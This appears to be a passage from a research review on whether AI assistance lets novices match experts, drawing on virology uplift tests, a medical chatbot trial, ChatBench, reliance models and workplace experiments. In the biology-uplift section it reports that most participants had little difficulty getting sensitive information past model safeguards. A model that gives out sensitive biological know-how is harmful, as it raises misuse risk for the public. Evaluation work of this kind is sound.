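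All-or-nothing scoring enlarges some differences and shrinks others. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, the VCT scores would mean that novices alone judged about 61% of statements correctly, assisted novices 81% and virologists 78%. On this scale, assisted novices would have closed about 117% of the gap instead of 132%. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections participants would have had to add or remove to reach the right answer, and assisted novices were closer than unassisted novices at every half-hourly check. This supports the uplift but not the lead over experts, because the comparison didn't include experts.

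The uplift on these tests is probably real and large, since it is far bigger than any of these flaws seems likely to produce. The evidence that assisted novices are better than virologists is much weaker, because giving the experts a few more minutes or choosing slightly different questions could have reversed the result on the VCT.

Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. When they said they were 100% confident, people with AI were right about 45% of the time and people without it about 35%. On the models' safeguards, Zhang and colleagues say in the abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. That figure is the share whose notes showed no sign of difficulty when an AI model read them, which is slightly different from the share who said they had none.

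### A medical trial in which the rule failed badly

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from the common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

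Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

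When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

People assigned a model did no better at choosing care than the group that used its own methods, and they did worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in that group. A forecaster who had seen only the models' scores would have wrongly predicted a large benefit from using them.

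The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates how much of the models' ability was lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. Users scored at least 12 points lower than the models on that question, which is still a serious shortfall.

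No doctors took the test under the same rules as the public, so the trial can't show how much of the gap between the two groups AI closed. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting patients to mention details they left out. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

The medical trial and the biology study differ in several ways, so it is not certain why their results differ. The biology participants had hours, several models and fully written questions, while the medical participants received £2.25 each, used one model and had to decide which details of the scenario to mention. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The medical participants also needed help less, because the scenarios were about common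 conditions and people could look up symptoms on the National Health Service website. A novice who would get 5% of virology questions right without a model has much more to gain.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether scores on a standard exam could have predicted the problem. From MedQA, a test built from medical licensing exams, they selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human. But a model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well its users handled that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

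### Converting exam questions into conversations

Medical advice may be unusual because the patient has facts that the model lacks. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by giving people the exam question itself. Its 396 questions covered mathematics from primary school to university, basic physics and moral judgements. They came from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions also used in the 2022 sandwiching experiment.

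The main analysis included 650 people recruited online, who earned 10 cents for each right answer. Each answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller and weaker model. Some attempted each question before consulting the chatbot, and others used it from the start.

The researchers scored the models alone in two ways. The usual method, which makes the model reply with a single letter, missed users' average accuracy by 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely and then extracting its choice reduced the error to 10 points. Free answers are a better basis for forecasts because they resemble what a person would see, but a 10-point error is still larger than the assisted novices' lead over the virologists on the VCT.

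Predicting users' accuracy on individual questions was harder. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. If users had performed like the model, it would have been around 0.9.

The model's accuracy predicted uplift even less well, correlating at only about 0.27 with how much people improved on a question, because improvement also depends on what they could do alone. Combining the model's accuracy with people's unaided accuracy better predicted their assisted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.55 for people who tried the question first and 0.63 for people who went straight to the chatbot.

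Chang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, working alone, was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they tried the question first. GPT-4o's users did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, whereas Llama's users did better than their model slightly more often than they did worse. People appear to have corrected some of Llama's mistakes without getting the full benefit of GPT-4o's ability.

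The simple rule relies on people copying the question in and accepting the reply. Only 34% of the conversations went like this. Among conversations where the user ended up wrong on a question GPT-4o always got right alone, the model had given the user the right answer in just 36%. People often asked a slightly different question or left out something important.

ChatBench has no expert baseline, and its participants answered mostly school-level questions for small sums of money. Someone spending 90 minutes on a virology problem might be more careful. The experiment is still useful here because the model and the user faced the same questions, which removes one explanation for the failure in the medical trial. Users can fall well short of the model even when all the information it needs is on their screen.

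### Replacing the user with a simulation

If a model's own score is a poor forecast and experiments with people are expensive, a second AI model could play the user. Both research teams tried this.

Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a patient with no medical knowledge. It read a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. A forecaster relying on these results would still have greatly overestimated how well the human participants did.

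The simulated patients also did poorly at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When they chose the right care 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only 2 to 3 points more often, and that estimate is very uncertain. This is partly because the simulated patients rarely differed from one another. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten made the right choice or all ten made the wrong one. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results had no relationship.

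Chang and colleagues started with a similar simulation, then trained it on real conversations about 237 of their questions and kept the other 159 questions for testing. The table gives the correlation between each forecast and real users' accuracy on the test questions that enough people had answered.

| Forecast based on | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
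| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulation predicted less accurately than ignoring the user and letting the model answer freely. It made too few human mistakes, so it predicted perfect scores on many questions that real people often got wrong. Training improved it a lot, but for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the trained simulation was barely better than the free answers, with an average error of 17 points compared with 20. For GPT-4o, its average error was 15 points, also compared with 20.

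The trained simulation also had an easy test, because it had already learned from people using the same two models on the same subjects. The experiment did not test whether the simulation could predict how people would use a new model or handle a specialist subject. So far, a simulation that forecasts reasonably well requires the kind of human experiment it is supposed to replace, but it could still save money by extending a small experiment to more questions.

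### What a score is worth for different tasks

Test scores are most useful for self-contained questions with definite answers, where a novice can paste in everything the model needs. For these questions, a forecaster can reasonably start from the model's free-answer score and subtract some points for what is lost when a novice uses it. In the biology study, this difference ranged from almost nothing to 24 points. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored about 17 points higher than the experts, but the novices still did not outscore them. It is much safer to forecast that novices will match unaided experts when the model leads by 30 points, as Beam does on the text-only VCT, provided that the gap between model and novice doesn't widen with stronger models.

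A model's test score is a much poorer guide to how well a novice will do with it when the novice has to supply the facts. Patients choose which symptoms to mention, and a client with a legal problem may not know which detail matters. In an exam question, someone who understood the subject has already chosen what to include. When users have to make that choice, the score is a poor guide to whether they will do better than people with a search engine. A forecaster needs at least a small trial in which people describe the problem in their own words.

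When novices already have the right source, their score without AI may matter more than the model's score. Long-Form Virology is only one exercise and has serious flaws, but a model can't add much if people can work out most of the answer from a paper they have been given. Forecasters should measure what novices can do without AI before using a model's score to predict uplift.

Long technical tasks are the hardest to forecast from a model's average score. In the biology study, AI raised scores by 61 points on one of three programming tasks but did not raise them on another. Someone who knew only the model's average over the three would have had little idea what to expect on either task. Written tests are even weaker evidence about hands-on laboratory work, which the research group Active Site has tested in a separate trial.

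Novices may also succeed on tasks where the model alone scores poorly. ChatBench includes questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that some people using the model answered correctly. In nearly half of those successful conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the person asked. A developer who rules out dangerous uplift because a model tests poorly is assuming that users won't find a better way to ask than the test did.

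## How much of a model's ability gets through to the person using it?

People who use a model often score lower than the model does alone, as assisted novices did on two of the biology tests and members of the public did in the medical chatbot trial. A forecaster needs to know how much lower, because a model can outscore the experts while its users still fall short of them. One way to estimate the gap is to follow a question from when someone types it until they settle on an answer, and ask how often things go wrong along the way.

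### Three steps and an equation

The person gives the model the facts it needs, the model answers, and the person accepts or rejects the answer. If a patient makes the wrong decision about a bad headache, the patient may have forgotten to mention a stiff neck, the model may have misread the symptoms, or the patient may have ignored good advice. A more accurate model would misread symptoms less often, but it might not help a patient who ignores its advice.

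Let $a$ be the model's accuracy in that person's hands, meaning how often it gives the right answer to what this person actually types. Let $F_1$ be the chance that the person ends up right when the model is right, and $F_0$ the chance that they end up right when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{assisted accuracy} = a \times F_1 + (1 - a) \times F_0$$

This always holds because the model is either right or wrong on each question. Forecasts go wrong when someone guesses the three values badly or measures them in one setting and applies them to another.

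The first step is part of $a$, so $a$ can fall below the model's test score when people change the question or leave out something important, as they often did in ChatBench.

$F_1$ and $F_0$ also measure more than trust. $F_1$ includes questions the person would have got right without the model. $F_0$ requires the person to doubt a wrong answer and then find the right one. Doubt is enough on a true-or-false question, but a novice who distrusts a model's answer about a failed virology experiment may have no better answer.

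Take an invented test on which experts score 65%.

| | $a$ | $F_1$ | $F_0$ | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 58% |
| Same novice, better model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% |
| Same model, better acceptance | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Same model, novice copies every answer | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The better model is 10 points more accurate, but the novice gains only 6 points and still trails the experts. Each extra point of model accuracy raises the novice's accuracy by $F_1 - F_0$, or 0.6 of a point. The novice could close the gap with the same model by accepting more of its right answers.

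The novice in the first row would do much better by copying. People improve on a model only if the wrong answers they fix outnumber the right answers they throw away, which happens when

$$a < \frac{F_0}{F_0 + (1 - F_1)}$$

The limit for this novice is 0.25, so their judgement would improve on a model's answers only if the model were wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports measured rates for questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right 60% of the time. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. By the equation, they would have scored about 73%, 13 points above the model. At the same rates with a 90% accurate model, they would score about 85%, 5 points below it. Their score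 would fall below the model's once its accuracy passed about 81%.

### Why the two acceptance rates can change together

In the example, $F_1$ rose and $F_0$ stayed the same, which is hard to achieve in practice. If people can't tell which answers are wrong, anything that makes them trust the model more will make them accept more of its mistakes too.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that physicians gave with and without a model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time when the model gave it. Those who had been right resisted the model's advice 64.6% of the time when it was wrong.

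These averages combine very different results for answers with and without a supporting citation. Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 34% when it didn't, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. At those rates, citations lead to more correct final answers only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right. The cited answers may also have differed from the others in ways that affected how convincing they were.

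Unlike the physicians, a novice who would get 5% of the questions right alone has hardly any correct answers to lose by trusting the model, so $F_0$ starts close to zero and extra trust does less harm.

The same kind of help can improve both rates. In the LSAT experiment, explanations produced both the highest agreement with right answers and the highest recovery from wrong ones of all the kinds of help participants received. This may be because an LSAT question contains what someone needs to check an argument, whereas a physician would have to look up the cited source. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of models that ask the user a question before answering, reviews similarly mixed evidence. Explanations can make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, but in one earlier experiment sources helped people reject wrong answers.

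Changing the model can change all three quantities. A stronger model may make only subtle mistakes, and people who have seen it succeed many times may stop checking its work. $F_1$ would then rise and $F_0$ would fall, so a forecaster who changed only $a$ would get the wrong result.

Feedback also helps people judge how much to rely on a model. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each question and needed only a few rounds to adjust their reliance to the model's accuracy. They seemed to notice few signs of error in the wrong answers themselves. People seldom get such prompt and clear feedback outside experiments, so acceptance rates from studies that provide it, including the 2022 sandwiching experiment, probably make users look better at judging a model's answers than they would be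 in practice.

### People who know their own limits

People who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to defer to an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 people recruited online. Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person shown was over 21. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

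Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The AI itself would have ranked in the top 6% of people working alone, so nearly all of them would have done better by copying it. But 68% of the people who had the AI did worse than it did, and they repeated its estimate only 6% of the time.

Caplin and colleagues measured each person's accuracy and calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) on photographs shown without AI estimates. Less accurate people gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. People who had low accuracy and were aware of it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

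Overconfident people lost the most accuracy on photographs that the AI got right, which lowers $F_1$. Underconfident people lost the most on those it got wrong, which lowers $F_0$. Almost 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

The AI also narrowed the spread in performance between people. The gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles shrank from 5.84 points to 3.86. Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have shrunk to 2.30 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the weakest performers also tended to misjudge themselves the most. That estimate needs caution because nobody in the experiment received calibration training, and people who become calibrated through training may not behave like those who already were.

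Judging ages takes no special training, so these results compare better and worse amateurs, not novices and experts. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found the same pattern in data from professional radiologists, who gained more when their unaided accuracy was lower and when their confidence was closer to their accuracy (better calibration). An earlier analysis of the same radiologists looked at accuracy but not calibration, and found no reliable link between accuracy and gains. The replication makes the original finding more credible, but one of the original researchers wrote it and it used existing data, so a new experiment by another team would be stronger evidence.

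People's calibration may also change when they use the AI. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), only 2 of 11 radiologists had confidence that tracked their accuracy well when working alone, compared with 8 of 11 when they had a model's support. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to measure calibration under the conditions being forecast.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

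The professional data came from an experiment in which good advice did not help on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

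The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because a gain and a loss cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain. Extra information can't make people less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have combined the AI's estimate with their own judgement incorrectly.

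To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

A radiologist who weighed the AI's evidence and their own judgement correctly would have $b = d = 1$. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 50%, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The probability should rise to 80%, but with a weight of 0.26 it rises only to about 59%.

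Giving the AI too little weight would reduce its benefit but not cause harm, because the radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as entirely new evidence. Both estimates are based on the same X-ray, so the radiologist's own estimate already includes part of what the AI detects. This mistake can push radiologists the wrong way, for example when the AI's estimate is lower than theirs but still high enough to look like a reason for concern.

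Someone who correctly combined the AI's assessments with the radiologists' would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so each had useful information the other lacked. But given how radiologists actually behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should leave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### What hundreds of experiments have in common

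People working with AI usually do better than they would alone, but not better than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

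When people were better at the task than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One of the experiments kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so most of them would have done better to copy it. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they accepted all its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

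A novice with a strong model is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, so the natural starting forecast is a score between what the novice and the model would each get alone. With the AI's help, the people judging reviews closed 78% of the gap between their own score and the AI's. Whether closing that much of the gap is enough to match an expert depends on where the expert's score falls between the two, which the meta-analysis doesn't measure.

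Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots. Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, but a larger analysis limited to generative AI suggests that the problem persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

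AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The experiments also varied greatly. Still, each effect has the same direction in two largely separate sets of studies, one of them assembled by hand.

The two analyses agree less on what helps. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer data they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, as was dividing the task between the person and the AI. Neither analysis can show that these features caused the gains, because experiments that used them may have differed in other ways.

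### Predicting designs that nobody has tried

An average over past experiments is a poor guide to one particular tool. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to predict how well people will do under a new way of working with AI by measuring how they respond to AI advice under an existing one. They call this response a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains everything about people's behaviour that the prediction needs.

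In 2024, researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate $x$ of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates against how often such statements were true. They measured $V(x)$, the share of people who were right when the AI's estimate was $x$.

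$V(x)$ applies the accuracy equation separately at each level of AI confidence. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. Overall, people scored 73.5% and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The scores are close because people improved on the AI in some cases and did worse than it in others, not because they copied it.

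To predict the result of a new design, the researchers work out how often it would show people each value of $x$ and average $V(x)$ accordingly:

$$\text{predicted accuracy} = \sum_x V(x) \times (\text{share of cases showing } x)$$

The AI's accuracy replaces $V(x)$ for any cases it decides by itself. The team made its predictions before testing them on new participants.

| Design | Predicted | Observed |
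|---|---|---|
| People see every AI estimate (same as the first experiment) | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see no AI estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the actual score. This was a strict test because four of the designs were new and the researchers had committed to numerical predictions, and few forecasts about people and AI have passed one as strict. But even the unchanged design scored 1.2 points lower the second time. If experts and assisted novices are expected to finish a point or two apart, this method can't be used to predict which group will score higher.

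The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason from the radiologists. In the same kind of updating equation, their weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own judgement. They gave the AI nearly the right weight but were far too confident in themselves. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, acceptance rates measured on experts will be misleading for forecasts about novices.

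### When a measured response carries over

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which cases received that probability. This was not quite true even in the fact-checking experiment. People without AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. The error was small there because human and AI judgements were only weakly related. It could be larger in radiology, where both depend on the same image.

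The people and the task also have to stay similar. $V(x)$ for adults checking facts for 35 cents each is weak evidence about chemistry students or nurses, who have different knowledge and different reasons to make an effort. Effort also changes with the advice. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. The method accounts for this only if people would adjust their time in the same way with the new tool.

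Forecasting the effect of a new model also requires assuming that people will respond to a given level of confidence as they did before. Agarwal and colleagues made this assumption to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. Sol with web access classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. People who see its assessments would classify an estimated 83.0% correctly, about 9 points more than the 74.1% estimated for GPT-4o. So although people slightly improved on GPT-4o's accuracy, they would be less accurate than Sol alone. No one has tested this prediction with participants.

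Conversations with a chatbot differ even more from the original experiment. A chatbot usually gives prose instead of a calibrated probability, and its answer depends on what the user tells it. The fact-checkers never had to explain the problem to the AI, so even a perfect measurement of $V(x)$ could miss the loss at that first step.

### When deferring more helps and when it does harm

A novice whose model is much stronger than they are can often raise their score fastest by trusting it more. Copying the model's answers would take the novice in the first example from 58% to 80%, past the experts. If someone can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, switching to its answers will help on any group of questions where the model is right more often than they are.

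A good overall score can hide a group of questions on which the model is worse than the person using it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 20% of unusual ones, and experts are right on 65% of both. If one case in five is unusual, a novice who copies the model scores 80% and beats the experts. If half are unusual, the same novice scores 57.5% and does worse than the experts. An expert might notice that the model's answer doesn't fit an unusual case, but a novice may not know that the case is unusual. Before predicting that novices can match experts by deferring to the model, forecasters need to check that the test has the same mix of cases as the work it represents.

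People's sense of whether they can trust an answer is a poor safeguard against mistakes. In the LSAT experiment, participants rated the explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, but failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

Deferring to the model also fails when the novice is supposed to supervise it. Copying every answer raises the score in the first example by 22 points but lowers $F_0$ from 0.1 to zero, so a forecast about human oversight has to predict $F_0$ directly.

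## Which gaps between novices and experts has AI closed in experiments on professional work?

A forecaster who has not measured how a group of novices uses a model can use workplace experiments in which similar people in similar jobs got AI as a reference class. The results of these experiments depend heavily on how much the novice already knows about the expert's work. A new customer-support agent does the same job as an experienced one, whereas a software developer who has to write a marketing article may not know what a good one looks like.

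Most of these experiments used models from before 2025, so their results are a better guide to which kinds of gap close easily than to how much of a gap a current model would close. Publication dates can make results look more recent than they are. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute notes in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) that a well-known trial with management consultants was formally published in March 2026, but the working paper came out in September 2023 and the consultants used GPT-4.

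### Gaps between people who do the same job

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to a summary by Cruces and colleagues. The newest or least skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 444 college-educated professionals doing writing tasks. It raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations, and those whose initial writing was weaker gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar result among 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 did well, the half with lower initial scores improved by about 43% and the other half by about 17%.

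These percentages don't show how much of the gap AI closed, because that also depends on how large the gap was at the start. For the consultants, 1.43 divided by 1.17 is about 1.22, so the two halves would perform equally well with AI if the stronger half had started about 22% ahead. If its lead had been larger, the stronger half would still be ahead with AI.

The gaps in these studies are also fairly small. Cruces and colleagues point out that companies hire people with similar backgrounds for the same job, so the studies compare better and worse workers in one occupation rather than novices and experts.

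Their own experiment, run in Argentina in late 2025, included a wider range of people. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Giving both groups GPT-4.1 closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. This was a newer model than those used in the other workplace experiments described here.

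Cruces and colleagues suggest that the assistant did the parts less educated people found hardest, forming a response and putting it into good prose. These participants still had to judge the assistant's text and combine it with their own. More educated participants were more likely to give the assistant structured instructions, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead. Scores with AI remained widely spread, so everyone hitting the top of the scale doesn't seem to explain the convergence.

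### Cases in which stronger performers gained more

AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI assistant that offered business advice. Cruces and colleagues report that the assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. It helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well but hurt those who had been doing badly.

The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to do more for themselves than the professionals and consultants in the other experiments, who had a set task and were judged by the researchers on what they wrote. The entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask, pick out the advice that suited their business and carry it out with real money. Someone who was already bad at running a business may well be bad at all of this. That probably explains much of the difference in results, although it is an inference from how the studies differ,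 and nobody has tested it by changing one feature at a time.

Roldan found that debaters with higher ability gained more from AI in a university debating competition. Cruces and colleagues think people may differ in how much value they can get from AI.

Results for software developers conflict. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues analysed data from more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced developers, with little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. In everyday work, developers choose when and how to use AI, so some of this difference may come from experienced developers using it better. A forecast based only on the experiments could therefore overestimate what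 novices will gain after a general release.

### People who can't program, tested against programmers

Experiments that compare people across occupations test more directly whether novices can match experts. In an early one, reported in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022), researchers hired 100 programmers and 50 people who couldn't program from the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to recreate two web pages from pictures. The non-programmers used GPT-3 for both pages. The programmers used it for only one, which let the researchers compare each programmer's work with and without it.

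Participants typed a description of each part of the page, such as a green button with certain words on it. GPT-3 wrote the code, and the part appeared on screen immediately. If it looked wrong, participants could delete it and describe it differently. The researchers counted a page as correct if it earned at least 90% of the points for position, content, colour and function.

The non-programmers did about as well as the programmers and cost less to employ. Neither the non-programmers nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone, so AI closed nearly the whole gap. The supplement to a later version of the paper, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, compares the two groups' speeds when both had GPT-3. Programmers were 7% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% slower to 24% faster. GPT-3 had also made the programmers faster, so non-programmers using it were probably at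 least as fast as programmers without it.

This gap was unusually easy to close, because anyone can see whether a button matches the picture and the researchers had built software that gave GPT-3 examples of what to write. The result is weak evidence about programs whose faults don't show on screen, such as a payment system with a security flaw.

### Consultants doing data scientists' work

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants harder technical work. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned 986 consultants to use either GPT-4 or search engines and programming websites. Both groups received 15 to 20 minutes of training in their tools. Only 573 people started and 487 finished, but dropout was similar in both groups.

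The researchers gave each person two of three tasks, with 90 minutes per task. The coding task involved cleaning and combining sales data in Python. The statistics task asked people to check an AI's analysis and explain why a model was performing badly. For the prediction task, they had to build a model of football results and decide whether it was reliable enough to base investments on. GPT-4 was useful for all three, but its answers would have been wrong without human help, so copying them would not have worked as it did in some of the earlier examples.

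The expert baseline came from 44 BCG data scientists who volunteered to do the tasks without AI. The table shows how far the consultants fell short of that baseline. The prediction task has its own scale, based on how far a consultant's answer was from the data scientists' answers.

| Task | Shortfall without AI | Shortfall with AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points | 78% |
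| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points | 63% |
| Prediction | 0.43 | 0.26 | 40% |

At coding, consultants with GPT-4 averaged 14 points less than the data scientists, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Wiles and colleagues conclude from this that the consultants did just as well, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two groups perform equally, especially with so few experts. The data scientists also had no AI, and with it they might have pulled ahead again.

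Among consultants comfortable with coding, GPT-4 closed 91% of the gap on the coding task and 76% on statistics, leaving them 5 points behind on each. They remained 20 points behind on prediction. In its own account of the experiment, BCG reports that people with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher with AI than less experienced colleagues on all three tasks, including the one that involved no coding. BCG suggests this is because programmers learn to break a problem into pieces they can check.

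Even so, consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score on the coding task with GPT-4, compared with 29% without it. This closed about 77% of the gap, close to the average. BCG warns that these consultants had some relevant experience. Most consultants clean data with tools that don't require programming, so they knew what a correct result should look like.

Participants had less to guide them in the prediction task. GPT-4 often got the goal wrong when they pasted in the whole problem, and they had to break it into parts and explain what they wanted. BCG says people with AI scored higher on average on this task than people without it, but were also more likely to be misled.

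In a later test without AI, the consultants who had used GPT-4 answered technical questions about data science no better than the other group. They were also worse at predicting which problems GPT-4 could solve, and had too much confidence in it. They had used it for only a few hours and didn't know a test was coming, so they might have learned more with longer practice.

### Marketers, technologists and the "GenAI wall"

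*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment that varied how closely novices' usual work resembled the experts'. It took place at IG, a British financial trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website, and tested whether AI could help two other groups write these articles. Marketing specialists worked in a related area but didn't normally write such articles, while software developers and data scientists had no background in marketing or content writing.

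The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without IG's own AI tools. Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. IG's head of research supplied the scoring chart. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the average scores, out of 5, for the people who had AI.

| Task, with AI | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
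|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the article | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing the article | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

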